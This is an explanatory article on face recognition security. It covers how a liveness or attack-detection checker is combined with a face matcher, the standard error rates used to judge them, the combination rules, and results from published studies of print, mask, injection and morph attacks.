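# Using a second AI model to check images in face recognition

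## What a face matcher decides and what it leaves unchecked

Face recognition software recognises people from images of their faces. It is used to unlock phones, give bank customers access to their accounts, compare travellers with their passports at border gates, and search police photo collections for suspects. Every such system is built around a matcher, a model that scores how alike two face images are.

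A high match score does not show how an image was produced. A customer facing her phone and a good print of her face can both score high, so many operators add a second model, the checker, which judges whether an image is genuine, unaltered and captured live. For systems that follow US federal rules, the authentication volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires some check of this kind wherever a face is used to log in. It only recommends one for fingerprints and irises.

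### From camera to decision

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the steps from camera to match. First, a face detector finds the region of the image that contains a face. An alignment step then rotates and scales that region so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%. Some systems also correct for pose or lighting at this point. A deep neural network then converts the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that compactly describes it. Developers train the network so that pictures of the same person produce vectors close together and pictures of different people produce vectors far apart, even when pose, lighting, expression and age differ.

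What remains is a comparison. The system holds another vector, computed from a reference image that the person supplied at enrolment or that a passport carries, and measures how near the two vectors are. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when both point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If s reaches a threshold t, which the operator has set beforehand, the system reports a match.

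Two captures of one face never give exactly the same vector, so the operator has to choose a threshold t, the lowest similarity score that counts as a match. Any choice brings errors. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score t or higher, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below t. Raising t reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Operators usually favour a low false match rate because, as NIST notes, a genuine user who is turned away can often try again or log in by another method.

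The companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allows at most one false match in 10,000 and one false non-match in 100 for identity proofing, in which a new user shows who they are. Good matchers do much better. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports results from March 2026 from NIST's public test of more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs wrongly rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs, at a threshold that accepted one different-person pair in a million.

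These figures describe one-to-one verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system compares the new image with that person's reference alone. In one-to-many identification, the person need not claim an identity. The system compares the new image with every entry in a gallery, either to find the person's name or to check whether they have already enrolled under a different one. If each comparison had an independent probability f of a false match, a search through N people would return at least one wrong person with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in 10,000 and 10,000 people in the gallery, that comes to 63%. Real comparisons are not independent, but the risk still grows with the size of the gallery, so large galleries need far stricter thresholds. NIST limits the false positive identification rate, the share of searches that wrongly identify another person as a match,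 to one in 1,000. It also requires a manual review before an operator declines anyone's enrolment because of a search result. Police investigators often use no threshold, and instead examine the best candidates the system returns. According to NIST, aircraft boarding and access control do need a threshold, because false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in.

### A photograph of the right person

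Suppose someone holds a sharp photograph of Anna up to the camera of a system in which she is enrolled. The detector finds the face in the photograph, and alignment puts the eyes and mouth in their standard positions. The network returns a vector close to the one on file, and the score clears the threshold. Every component has worked as designed, and the matcher has correctly identified the face as Anna's. But the operator wanted to know whether Anna herself was there, and none of these steps checks that.

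The false match rate measures how often a matcher confuses two different people, so a matcher that confuses only one pair in a million may still accept a photograph of the enrolled person nearly every time. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, part of the agency's continuing test of recognition algorithms, compares high-quality frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The false matches come mainly from anatomical likeness and occur even in pristine images. Neither person in a pair is trying to pass for the other. NIST restricts biometrics at login partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

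In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) used 1,608 images of volunteers wearing T-shirts printed with computer-generated faces. Three face detectors found the printed face in more than 99% of cases on average, and two recognition systems accepted about 99% of the attacks. The proportion of impersonation attacks that a whole system accepts is called the impostor attack presentation accept rate, or IAPAR. The 99% acceptance rate applies when the system processes the printed face rather than the wearer's own, which the detectors also found in most poses, and when the attacker knows the reference image, as someone holding another person's identity document would. Such faces also reach recognition systems when no one intends fraud. Among the images in its one-to-many tests, NIST (2021) found faces on T-shirts, in tattoos and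 in photographs on the wall behind the subject.

Ibsen and colleagues found that most earlier studies reported acceptance rates above 90% for ordinary prints and faces shown on screens. The notable exception was an algorithm that also rejected many genuine users at the same threshold. To them, the results suggested that matchers with better accuracy on genuine images are more vulnerable to these attacks. A likely reason is that developers train matchers to disregard differences in lighting, sharpness and pose between two images of the same person, and many of the differences between a face and a good print of it are of this kind.

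Raising the matcher's threshold helps only against poor likenesses. Ibsen and colleagues review a study of custom silicone masks in which two commercial systems accepted up to 28.2% of the attacks at a threshold set for a 0.1% false acceptance rate, but stopped them at a stricter threshold set for 0.01%. Those masks presumably resembled their targets only roughly. A good photograph can resemble Anna about as closely as a fresh capture of her, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the photograph would often exclude Anna too.

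A face is also not secret in the way a password is, because anyone can photograph it or find a picture of it online. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021) remark in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* that most unprotected systems are fooled by attacks that an ordinary person would notice at once.

### Where a false image can enter

Holding a photograph in front of the lens is the simplest presentation attack, an attempt to mislead the system by showing the camera something such as a print, a screen or a mask. The camera works properly and records what is in front of it. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues stress that the attacker needs no access to the inside of the system and hardly any knowledge of it.

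In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video into the system electronically, between the point of capture and the software that compares faces. According to NIST, a biometric comparison does not prevent this. In 2021 Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues classed all attacks past the sensor as indirect and left their prevention mostly to conventional computer security, since the attacker would need access to inner modules. Remote enrolment has weakened that division, because when a bank's customer uses her own phone, the person the bank wants to verify controls the capture device. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, NIST's test of checkers, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) point out that on personal devices a virtual camera, a program that supplies video in place of a real camera, is not easy to distinguish from the physical one. They did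 not include injection in their test. The European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* covers tests of defences against injection but does not cover the testing of presentation attacks.

A morph is a portrait blended from two people so that both can match it. If an authority accepts one for an identity document, the reference image is false from then on. Whoever later stands at the gate is live and the new capture is genuine, so a checker that examines only the new capture cannot detect the morph.

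An adversarial alteration is a change to an image or a face, computed to make a model give the wrong answer. It targets the step that turns a face into numbers. Kilany and Mahfouz describe changes too slight for people to see. An attacker can inject the altered image or put the pattern on a physical object. Ibsen and colleagues cite a small test with specially printed glasses in which the recognition system mistook the wearer for the target in an average of about 68% of video frames. In such cases the matcher itself is wrong, whereas with a plain photograph of the target it matches the face correctly but doesn't establish that the target is present.

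The categories overlap. The printed glasses are both an adversarial alteration and a presentation attack, and an attacker can show a generated video to the camera on a screen or deliver it by injection. The point of entry still matters for the defence because it determines which image a checker has to examine and what traces that image could contain.

Attackers also differ in their aims. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to recognise them as another person, for instance to unlock a phone or enter a building. In evasion, the attacker wants the system not to recognise them as themselves, perhaps to get past a watchlist or to enrol again under a new name. Impersonation requires a score above the threshold and evasion requires one below it, so a stricter matcher makes evasion easier. Evasion does not require a likeness of anybody, and Ngan and colleagues included ordinary protective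 face masks in their evasion tests. They also counted every impersonation attack as an attempt at evasion, reasoning that a person who tries to look like someone else is also trying not to look like themselves. Terms vary between fields. Kilany and Mahfouz call avoiding recognition "obfuscation" and use "evasion" for any attack that gives a finished model misleading input.

### The checker and its two errors

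A checker takes an image or a short video and returns a score for whether it shows an attack, not for whose face it shows. In the NIST test, the score runs from −1 (certain there is no attack) to +1 (certain there is one). The operator sets a threshold T, and the system flags any image or video that scores T or higher.

Two error rates, which the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines, follow from this. One concerns bona fide presentations, in which a genuine person uses the system as intended. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of these that the checker flags as attacks:

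BPCER(T) = bona fide presentations scoring T or more / all bona fide presentations.

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the checker passes as genuine:

APCER(T) = attacks scoring less than T / all attacks.

BPCER measures the inconvenience of repeated attempts and staff time, and APCER measures the fraud that gets past the checker. Lowering one can raise the other, as an invented example shows. Ten genuine users score −0.9, −0.8, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Ten attacks score −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0.

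| Threshold T | Genuine users flagged (BPCER) | Attacks passed (APCER) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 40% | 0% |
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 30% |

No threshold removes both errors, because the two sets of scores overlap. To reduce both at once, the operator needs a checker that separates the sets better.

Where to set T depends on the use. Ngan and colleagues contrast automated border gates with access to bank accounts. At a gate, nearly everyone is honest and each false alarm takes up an officer's time, so the operator caps BPCER and accepts the attacks that get through. For a bank, one successful fraud can be expensive, so the bank caps APCER and turns away more of its own customers. NIST therefore publishes two figures for every checker, APCER with BPCER fixed at 1% and BPCER with APCER fixed at 1%. NIST counts an image that the checker cannot process as a detected attack, so failures on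 genuine images raise the checker's BPCER.

An impersonator has to get past both models, so IAPAR, not APCER alone, measures the risk to the operator. NIST requires an IAPAR below 7% for remote identity proofing. The matchers accepted the T-shirt prints about 99% of the time, so a checker would have to stop roughly 93 of every 100 to meet that limit, assuming the operator rejects every image the checker flags.

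The case for adding a second model depends on four conditions. The second model must catch false images that the matcher accepts. It must not miss the same false images as the other models in the system, since an image that they all miss gets through no matter how many models there are. The burden on genuine users it flags must be tolerable. And the people who rely on its results must use them only for what they show.

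## How the second verdict is combined with the match

A system with a checker has to combine two results from each attempt, the matcher's similarity score and the checker's attack score, into one decision. Developers have four main ways to do this: run the checker before the matcher, run it afterwards, run both at once and merge their scores, or train one network for both tasks.

### Four arrangements

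When the checker runs first, the matcher processes only the images that pass. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues note that each attempt takes longer on average, because the two delays add up, but that the matcher does no work on attacks the checker has stopped. This order avoids more work in one-to-many identification, where every image that reaches the matcher triggers a gallery search. It avoids little at a border gate, where almost everyone is honest and nearly every image passes through both models.

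With the matcher first, the checker examines only people who match. This order makes sense when the checker is slower than the matcher, for instance because it records the user's response to a command. If the matcher takes time m and the checker c, an average attempt takes c + pm with the checker first, where p is the share of attempts that the checker passes. With the matcher first, it takes m + qc, where q is the share that match. When most users are genuine, p and q are close to 1 and the order makes little difference to speed.

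If the thresholds stay the same and the system requires a pass from both models, the order in which they run doesn't change who gets in, but it does change what the operator learns. If the checker runs first in a one-to-many system, the operator never finds out whom a stopped attacker was trying to resemble. If the matcher runs first, an attacker with a poor likeness fails the match, and nobody records the attempt as an attack.

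Attackers can also learn from refusals. If they are told that the system could not confirm a live face, they know which model to work on next. If the matcher ran first, they also know that the likeness was good enough. An operator can give the same refusal in every case, but then genuine users do not learn what to correct, and the response time of a serial system may still reveal the stage at which an attempt failed.

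In a parallel arrangement, both models receive the image at the same time and a further step combines their scores. If the hardware can run both together, an attempt takes about as long as the slower model. Merging the scores lets a strong result from one model make up for a weak one from the other. A genuine user in bad light may pass because her match is excellent, but an attacker with a good photograph may pass for the same reason. Operators can avoid this by running the models in parallel but requiring the image to pass each one separately.

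*Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) combines matching and attack detection in one network. Its backbone is a Swin Transformer, an image network that works upwards from small patches to the whole picture. Classifiers attached to the local blocks check for signs of physical and digital attacks, and a separate output at the end of the network produces the face representation for matching. The two tasks conflict because a matcher should ignore small differences in texture and sharpness, while a checker depends on them. Taking the two outputs from different parts of the network is one way to ease that conflict. A single network also needs less computation than two. But an operator who retrains the checking part against a new kind of attack would probably have to test the matching part again too, and shared features could cause both outputs to be wrong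 on the same images.

### Three groups of people and three error rates

A matcher separates genuine users from ordinary impostors, who show their own faces while claiming to be someone else. A checker separates live people from attacks. *Anti-spoofing in action* (Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, 2013) pointed out that the combined system faces three groups, genuine users, ordinary impostors and attacks, and that the two models should disagree about the last two. The table shows the ideal result from each model, with a column for a second matcher.

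| Who is at the camera | Matcher | Second matcher | Checker | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | Pass | Pass | Pass | Accept |
| Ordinary impostor | Fail | Fail | Pass | Reject |
| Attacker with a good photograph | Pass | Pass | Fail | Reject |

The checker correctly passes an ordinary impostor, who is a live person in front of the camera, just as the matcher correctly matches a photograph of Anna to Anna.

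The table also shows why a second matcher is a poor substitute for a checker. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (Singh, Singh and Ross, 2019) reports that systems running several algorithms on the same sample often perform better when the algorithms supply complementary information. Two matchers may well supply it for ordinary impostors. If one matcher mistakes a stranger for Anna, another that relies on different features may give the stranger a lower score. But a good photograph of Anna does resemble her, so two accurate matchers will tend to both match it to her.

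Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2014), in *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks*, tested four matchers of different designs on the same set of attacks, which used printed photographs, photographs on screens and videos. The matchers accepted 91.5%, 88.5%, 95.0% and 92.6% of the attacks. A system that required a match from all four would still have accepted at least 67.6%, because the four rejection rates add up to only 32.4%. It would have accepted more if two or more matchers had rejected the same attack.

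A combined system needs three error rates, one for each group: the share of genuine users it rejects, the share of ordinary impostors it accepts, and the share of attacks it accepts. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* separates tests of the checker from tests of the full system. APCER applies to tests of the checker, while the corresponding rate for a full verification system is IAPAR, the share of impersonation attacks it accepts.

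Testers calculate these rates separately for each type of attack. Busch (2024) quotes the standard's definition of APCER, which covers attacks made with the same species of instrument, such as one kind of mask. A system that stopped every paper print but accepted half of all silicone masks would have error rates of 0% and 50%, and an average of the two would obscure its weakness against masks.

An invented example from ID R&D, a company that sells checkers, shows how the rates differ. The checker runs first and flags 420 of 10,000 genuine samples, a BPCER of 4.20%. It passes 4 of 1,000 attacks, an APCER of 0.4%. The matcher then rejects 5 of the remaining 9,580 genuine samples and accepts 3 of the 4 remaining attacks. Overall, the system accepts 3 of the 1,000 attacks, an IAPAR of 0.3%, and rejects 425 of the 10,000 genuine samples, or 4.25%.

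A system can easily achieve a low IAPAR by rejecting many genuine users, and one that rejected everyone would have a perfect IAPAR. The 2023 edition of the standard therefore added a relative IAPAR, on which such a system would score very poorly. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*, the relative measure combines the acceptance of attacks with the rejection of genuine samples.

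### Accepting only if both models pass

The simplest rule accepts an attempt only if the similarity score reaches the matcher's threshold t and the attack score is below the checker's threshold T. The error rates of the two models determine how this rule affects each of the three groups.

If a matcher has a false non-match rate of 1%, a checker has a BPCER of 3%, and the two errors occur independently, the system accepts 0.99 × 0.97 = 96.03% of genuine users and rejects 3.97%. The assumption of independence makes little difference here, because the rejection rate would be 3% if the checker also flagged every genuine user whom the matcher rejected, and 4% if the two models never rejected the same person.

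Ordinary impostors present their own live faces, so the checker rejects few of them. If the matcher falsely accepts one in 10,000 impostors and the checker flags 3% of those accepted, the false accept rate falls to 0.97 in 10,000.

For attacks the calculation is

IAPAR = (share of attacks that match) × (share of matching attacks that the checker passes).

If 90% of attacks match and the checker misses 5% of those, the system accepts 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of attacks. Adding the checker cuts successful attacks by a factor of 20, but the system also rejects genuine users roughly four times as often.

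Testers have to measure the second factor, the 5%, on attacks that match, because an APCER calculated over all attacks can be different. Suppose a test includes 100 attacks, of which 50 match and 50 are crude and fail to match. The checker catches all the crude attacks but misses 5 of the 50 that match. Its APCER is 5%, and multiplying this by the 50% of attacks that match gives an incorrect IAPAR of 2.5%. The true IAPAR is 5%, because all 5 missed attacks also match. The correct second factor is 10%, since the checker misses 5 of the 50 matching attacks.

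This pattern is plausible, because a sharper photograph or a better mask is likely to match more closely and show fewer signs of being fake. The error from multiplying the two rates is largest when few attacks match. With a match rate of 10% and an APCER of 5%, multiplication gives 0.5%, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. It cannot be higher, because every attack the system accepts must have passed the checker. A measured APCER is therefore an upper limit on IAPAR for the same attacks, provided that the system accepts an image only when both models pass it.

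Requiring two passes can also be less secure than it seems when the operator has a fixed limit on the rejection of genuine users. An operator who allows only 2% cannot use the two models above at their current thresholds and has to relax at least one of them. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of a face matcher combined with a fingerprint matcher, with each combination rule set to reject 2% of genuine users. The rule that used the lower of the two scores, which amounts to requiring both to pass the same threshold, accepted 3.8% of ordinary impostors and 53.5% of fake fingerprints, compared with 0.0% and 23.2% for a rule that added the scores. It did better than the sum on fake faces, accepting 9.3% compared with 15.3%. A matcher and a checker can have separate thresholds, so they need not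 do as badly, but a comparison of rules is fair only if each rejects the same share of genuine users.

### Merging the two scores

In their 2013 study, Chingovska and colleagues found only two earlier publications that combined a recognition system with spoof detection, both on fingerprints. They tested the combination for faces on Replay-Attack, a database of genuine and attack videos for 50 people. It also includes separate enrolment images, which a matcher needs. Their matcher was a statistical model of facial features, of a type older than today's deep networks. Without spoof detection, it accepted 0.05% of ordinary impostors and rejected 0.24% of genuine users, but accepted 91.54% of attacks.

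The researchers paired this matcher with three checkers in turn. One analysed texture in the image, one analysed how texture changed over time, and one compared the movement of the face with that of the background, since the two tend to move together when someone holds up a photograph. For each pair they tried four rules. The first required both models to pass. The second added the two scores. The third was logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score from examples and converts the weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1:

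h = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₀ + θ₁v + θ₂c)),

where v is the matcher's score, c is the checker's score (here higher for live faces) and the θ values are the learned weights. On a plot of one score against the other, this rule separates accepted from rejected attempts with a straight line. The fourth rule, polynomial logistic regression, adds the terms vc, v² and c², which allow the line to curve.

The first figure in each table cell is the average of two error rates, the acceptance of ordinary impostors and the rejection of genuine users. The second is the share of attacks accepted. The matcher alone had an average error rate of 0.14% and accepted 91.54% of attacks.

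| Rule | Checker: texture | Checker: texture over time | Checker: movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | 11.04% / 8.93% | 6.46% / 4.00% | 4.74% / 11.78% |
| Sum | 13.74% / 6.77% | 7.79% / 3.62% | 10.31% / 9.1% |
| Logistic regression | 5.17% / 15.05% | 2.75% / 9.02% | 2.26% / 35.34% |
| Polynomial regression | 3.08% / 27.1% | 1.48% / 13.67% | 1.75% / 39.61% |

Every combination accepted far fewer attacks than the matcher alone but made more ordinary recognition errors. Adding the scores stopped the most attacks but also reduced recognition accuracy the most. One likely reason for the lost accuracy is that an ordinary impostor is a live person and so gets a high score from the checker, which can make up for a poor match when the scores are added.

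The average in the first figure hides how many genuine users were rejected when both models had to pass. That rule cannot accept more ordinary impostors than the matcher does alone, which was 0.05%. With the checker that analysed texture over time, an average of 6.46% therefore means that the system rejected nearly 13% of genuine users, which few operators would tolerate. The checkers were weak by current standards, and the researchers had set them to make the two kinds of error about equally often, so this rejection rate reflects the checkers more than the rule.

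### The expected performance and spoofability curve

The table does not show which system is best, because that depends on how often attacks occur. Chingovska and colleagues addressed this problem in 2014. Researchers had usually set a system's threshold using only genuine users and ordinary impostors, then counted the attacks that got through, which makes the system look accurate but leaves it open to attack. Some had calculated a second threshold for attacks, but a system in use can have only one. Pooling impostors and attacks does not solve the problem either. In a database of 50 people, for example, testers can compare each genuine sample with the 49 other people but may have only one attack per sample. Impostor comparisons would then outnumber attacks by 49 to 1, a ratio unrelated to conditions at a real gate or on a phone.

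Their solution was to make the ratio an explicit choice. Let FRR be the share of genuine users that the system rejects, FAR the share of ordinary impostors that it accepts, and ω a weight between 0 and 1. The combined rate of wrongful acceptance is

FAR_ω = ω × IAPAR + (1 − ω) × FAR.

The weight ω can stand for the expected share of attacks among all illegitimate attempts, or for their relative cost. A second weight, β, sets the importance of wrongful acceptance against that of wrongful rejection. For each pair of weights, the tester uses one set of data to find the threshold at which β × FAR_ω and (1 − β) × FRR are as close as possible. The tester then applies that threshold to a separate set of data and calculates

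WER = β × FAR_ω + (1 − β) × FRR.

The expected performance and spoofability curve plots this weighted error against ω with β fixed, or against β with ω fixed. A buyer can use the part of the curve that fits the intended use. Chingovska and colleagues suggest that attacks are unlikely at a closely supervised airport gate and much more likely on an unsupervised portable device.

In the 2013 figures, whether adding a checker reduces the weighted error depends on ω. One combined system used polynomial regression to join the matcher with the checker that analysed texture over time. It accepted 1.14% of ordinary impostors and 13.67% of attacks, and rejected 1.82% of genuine users. With β at 0.5 and no attacks expected, adding the checker raises the weighted error from about 0.14% to 1.48%. If one illegitimate attempt in ten is an attack, adding it lowers the error from 4.7% to 2.1%. With the thresholds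 unchanged, the matcher alone and the combination have equal weighted errors when attacks make up about 3.4% of illegitimate attempts.

The 2014 evaluation applied the curve to the same four matchers and database. Before protection, the ranking of the matchers depended on ω. The matcher that accepted the most attacks at the usual threshold (95.0%) accepted the fewest when the threshold was set for frequent attacks. Its scores for genuine users and attacks were evidently further apart than one would expect from the 95.0% figure. Even with a raised threshold, the weighted error of some unprotected matchers rose to as much as 25%.

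The researchers then combined each matcher with all three checkers by polynomial regression. The weighted error stayed at or below 4.1% for every value of ω, and none of the four systems accepted more than 6% of attacks, even with a threshold set without considering attacks. The best system's weighted error ranged from 0.8% to 2.7%. These results come from 50 people and three familiar kinds of attack, and the combination rules were trained on examples of the same kinds. They show that a checker can protect a vulnerable matcher under those conditions, but not how well it would work against an attack unlike those in its training data.

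Much of the later research still covers checkers alone, as NIST's 2023 test did. *Ghost Attack* (2026) is an exception. It tested a new kind of altered face against a matcher, a morph detector and a checker together, and up to 32.75% of the attacks got past all three. The published success rates assume a false match rate of 5%, which is 500 times the maximum that NIST allows for identity proofing, and a stricter matcher would presumably have stopped more of the attacks. One of the measures counts a video as a success if the system accepts a single frame. That is realistic for a system that examines frames until one passes, but too harsh for one that combines evidence from the whole recording. The checker's threshold was more realistic, at a BPCER of 1%. The result is a warning that adding models does not guarantee a low IAPAR, but it does not show how many of these attacks a well-configured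 system would accept.

### How attack scores are distributed

Because making hundreds of fake faces and fingerprints is slow, some researchers assumed that attacks produce the same distribution of matching scores as genuine users. This let them test a combined system by drawing "attack" scores from the genuine ones. Biggio and colleagues checked the assumption against scores from actual fakes and found that it was seldom true. Most fakes scored between ordinary impostors and genuine users, and their scores depended mainly on how the attacker had made them.

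The researchers described an attack score as a random mixture,

S_attack = α × S_genuine + (1 − α) × S_impostor,

where α varies from one attack to the next according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the fake scores like an ordinary impostor and at α = 1 like the genuine user. The mean of α is the distance between the average attack score and the average impostor score, divided by the distance between the average genuine score and the average impostor score. For photographs displayed on a laptop screen the mean was 0.91, and for printed photographs 0.78. For 3D masks and for photographs taken without the target's cooperation it was 0.38.

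The old assumption that attacks match as often as genuine users was therefore nearly right for good photographs on screens and badly wrong for the masks. In the previous example, it would raise the assumed match rate for attacks from 90% to 99%, and the estimated IAPAR only from 4.5% to 4.95%. With cruder fakes, the overestimate could be many times larger.

An intermediate score can still be high enough to pass. Biggio and colleagues classed the masks as low-impact because their scores were rarely closer to the genuine user's than to the impostor's, but a matcher's threshold need not lie halfway between the two. Ibsen and colleagues cite studies of 3D masks in which most algorithms accepted more than 78% of attacks and the most resistant one accepted 65.7%. An operator can find out how many attacks pass the threshold in use only by testing attacks on that matcher.

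The assumption also led to worse rules for combining scores. Biggio and colleagues tested ten rules on pairs of face and fingerprint scores, using fakes they had not used to build their model. They set every rule to reject 2% of genuine users. Their overall rate of wrongful acceptance gave half the weight to ordinary impostors, a quarter to fake faces and a quarter to fake fingerprints.

Four of the rules used a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a pair of scores is for a genuine user with how probable it is for an impostor. The rule that ignored attacks had an overall rate of 10.2%. The rule that assumed attacks score like genuine users had an overall rate of 13.7% and accepted 49.8% of fake fingerprints. The rule that treated every attack score as equally likely had an overall rate of 13.2%. The rule that used the mixture model had an overall rate of 8.8% and accepted 31.9% of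 fake fingerprints. Making the wrong assumption about attacks therefore gave a worse overall rate than ignoring them. Such a rule probably reached its limit on rejecting genuine users by guarding against very high-scoring attacks that seldom occurred, so it had to be more lenient towards the lower-scoring attacks that did occur.

The results varied widely between the 25 runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 percentage points for these four rules, so their exact order is uncertain. Multiplying the two scores, without any model of attacks, gave the lowest rate of all, 7.1%. The study combined two matchers, so its findings apply to combining a matcher with a checker only by analogy. Biggio and colleagues left that combination to future work.

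### When a match counts against the person

All the rules so far assume that a match benefits the person at the camera. A watchlist system, however, compares each traveller with a gallery of wanted people, so a wanted traveller hopes that it will find no match.

The standard has separate measures for this case. For impostor attacks, it defines an identification rate, which measures how often a search returns the person the attacker is imitating or, in some uses, anyone at all. For evasion, it has a concealer attack presentation non-identification rate. The Czech standards site nlfnorm.cz lists both measures.

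Suppose an operator uses the same rule as for account login and reports a hit only if the matcher finds the person and the checker passes the image. If 100 wanted travellers disguise their faces, the matcher might still recognise 60 of them. The checker flags 95% of the disguises, whether or not the matcher recognises the person. Without the checker, the system would report all 60 correct hits. With it, the system discards 57 and reports 3, and a checker that flagged more disguises would discard even more.

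The remedy is to raise an alarm if either the matcher recognises a traveller or the checker flags the image. The system then reports the 60 travellers whom the matcher recognised and 38 of the other 40, for a total of 98. However, the checker will also flag some honest travellers. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, a gate that handles 10,000 people a day will stop about 100 more, and staff will have to look at each one.

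A system that discards flagged images also loses correct hits on wanted people who have not disguised their faces. At a BPCER of 3%, it loses about 3 of every 100 such hits.

The checker's result is still useful to the officer who receives a hit. The matcher may have found a wanted person's face on a bystander's T-shirt, and a flag on the image would help explain the mistake. For that purpose, the system should show the officer both results and leave the hit in place.

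Some systems need both kinds of rule. A passport office may compare an applicant with the photograph on their old passport and also search its whole gallery for the same face under another name. It should approve the application automatically only if the applicant matches the old photograph, the checker passes the new image and the search finds no match under another name. A flag from the checker is a reason to stop the application, but not to delete a hit from the search.

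## Detecting photos, screens and masks shown to the camera

When an attacker holds a printed photograph up to a camera, the camera records the paper as well as the picture, and the print lacks some of the colour and detail of the real face. Presentation attack detectors measure such traces of copying, or the absence of live facial features such as depth and natural movement.

### What the checker measures

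Skin has pores, fine hairs and gradual changes of colour. A print reproduces these as dots of ink, usually in a narrower range of colours, and loses the finest detail. Early checkers measured these differences in texture with formulas that researchers designed. Most current checkers are neural networks that learn the differences from labelled examples.

An image of a screen can show wavy bands called moiré, which appear when the screen's pixel grid and the camera sensor's grid have slightly different spacing. Because the bands repeat at regular intervals, software can find them by splitting the image into coarse and fine repeating patterns and looking for one that is unusually strong. Glass and glossy paper tend to reflect a lamp as a single sharp highlight, whereas a face scatters the light over the forehead, nose and cheeks.

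Depth distinguishes a head from any flat picture. When a live head turns, the nose shifts relative to the ears, which doesn't happen when someone tilts a flat photograph. Developers train some networks to estimate depth from a single image, producing a face-shaped depth map for genuine images and a flat one for attacks.

In a video, the checker can also look for blinking, slight swaying and the faint change in skin colour with each heartbeat. A still photograph shows none of these signs, but a video played on a tablet reproduces the blinks, so a checker that relied on blinking alone would accept it.

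A silicone mask that covers the whole head lacks most of these signs. It has real depth, shows no screen pattern and moves with the wearer, who blinks with their own eyes. The remaining signs are the look of the material and the edges around the eyes and mouth, so a checker that stops every photograph may still miss masks.

### Passive and active, software and hardware

A passive checker analyzes an image or video without asking the user to do anything. An active checker asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, and checks whether they do it. A photograph cannot respond, and a recorded video is unlikely to show the right movement at the right moment if the request is unpredictable. Asking the user to turn their head does not rule out a mask, because a person wearing one can still do so.

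Checkers also differ in the equipment they need. Software-based checkers use only the picture from an ordinary camera, while hardware-based checkers add other measurements. A time-of-flight sensor measures depth from the time light takes to return, and a near-infrared lamp and camera show how the surface reflects light outside the visible range. A device can also flash coloured light at the face and record how the reflection changes.

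Extra sensors give the checker more information, but the operator can use them only if it controls the device that takes the picture. Ngan and colleagues point out that it often doesn't. Passive software is then the only choice. For example, a shop may take a passport photograph with an ordinary portrait camera and send the passport office only the file. Some countries' border posts send images to a server that has to check them without help from the camera.

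### How one checker learns and scores

In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) built checkers from 30 vision encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers. One of the best was CLIP ViT-B/16, which had already learned general visual features by matching images with their captions. The researchers adapted it as follows.

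They began with labelled images. One of their four datasets, OULU-NPU, contains recordings of genuine users, printed photographs and screen replays, made with six mobile phones. Its training set has 4,800 genuine images and 19,200 attacks. A separate development set has 3,600 genuine images and 14,399 attacks, and a test set has 2,400 genuine images and 9,600 attacks.

The encoder divides each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a single feature vector h for the whole image. A small classifier with learned weights w and a learned constant b then computes w · h + b. It converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the same logistic formula that Chingovska and colleagues used to merge scores. A score near 1 indicates a genuine image, and a score near 0 indicates an attack. The scores in NIST's test run in the opposite direction.

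Training adjusts the numbers in the model so that genuine images score higher and attacks lower. Retraining a whole encoder takes a lot of computing, and labelled attacks are scarce, so the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves each original weight matrix W untouched and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + (α/r) AB.

The rank r sets the size of A and B, and α sets the strength of the correction. The researchers chose r = 8 and α = 16, which doubles the product AB before it is added. A typical attention matrix in CLIP ViT-B/16 is 768 by 768, or 589,824 numbers. With r = 8, A and B together have 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. Only A, B, w and b change during training.

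The researchers then ran the trained model on the development set and chose the threshold at which APCER and BPCER were equal. Suppose this threshold is 0.7. A new image with w · h + b = 2.2 scores 0.90, so the checker passes it. A screen replay with w · h + b = −1.4 scores 0.20, so the checker flags it.

Finally, they applied the same threshold to the test set and reported the average classification error rate,

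ACER = (APCER + BPCER) / 2.

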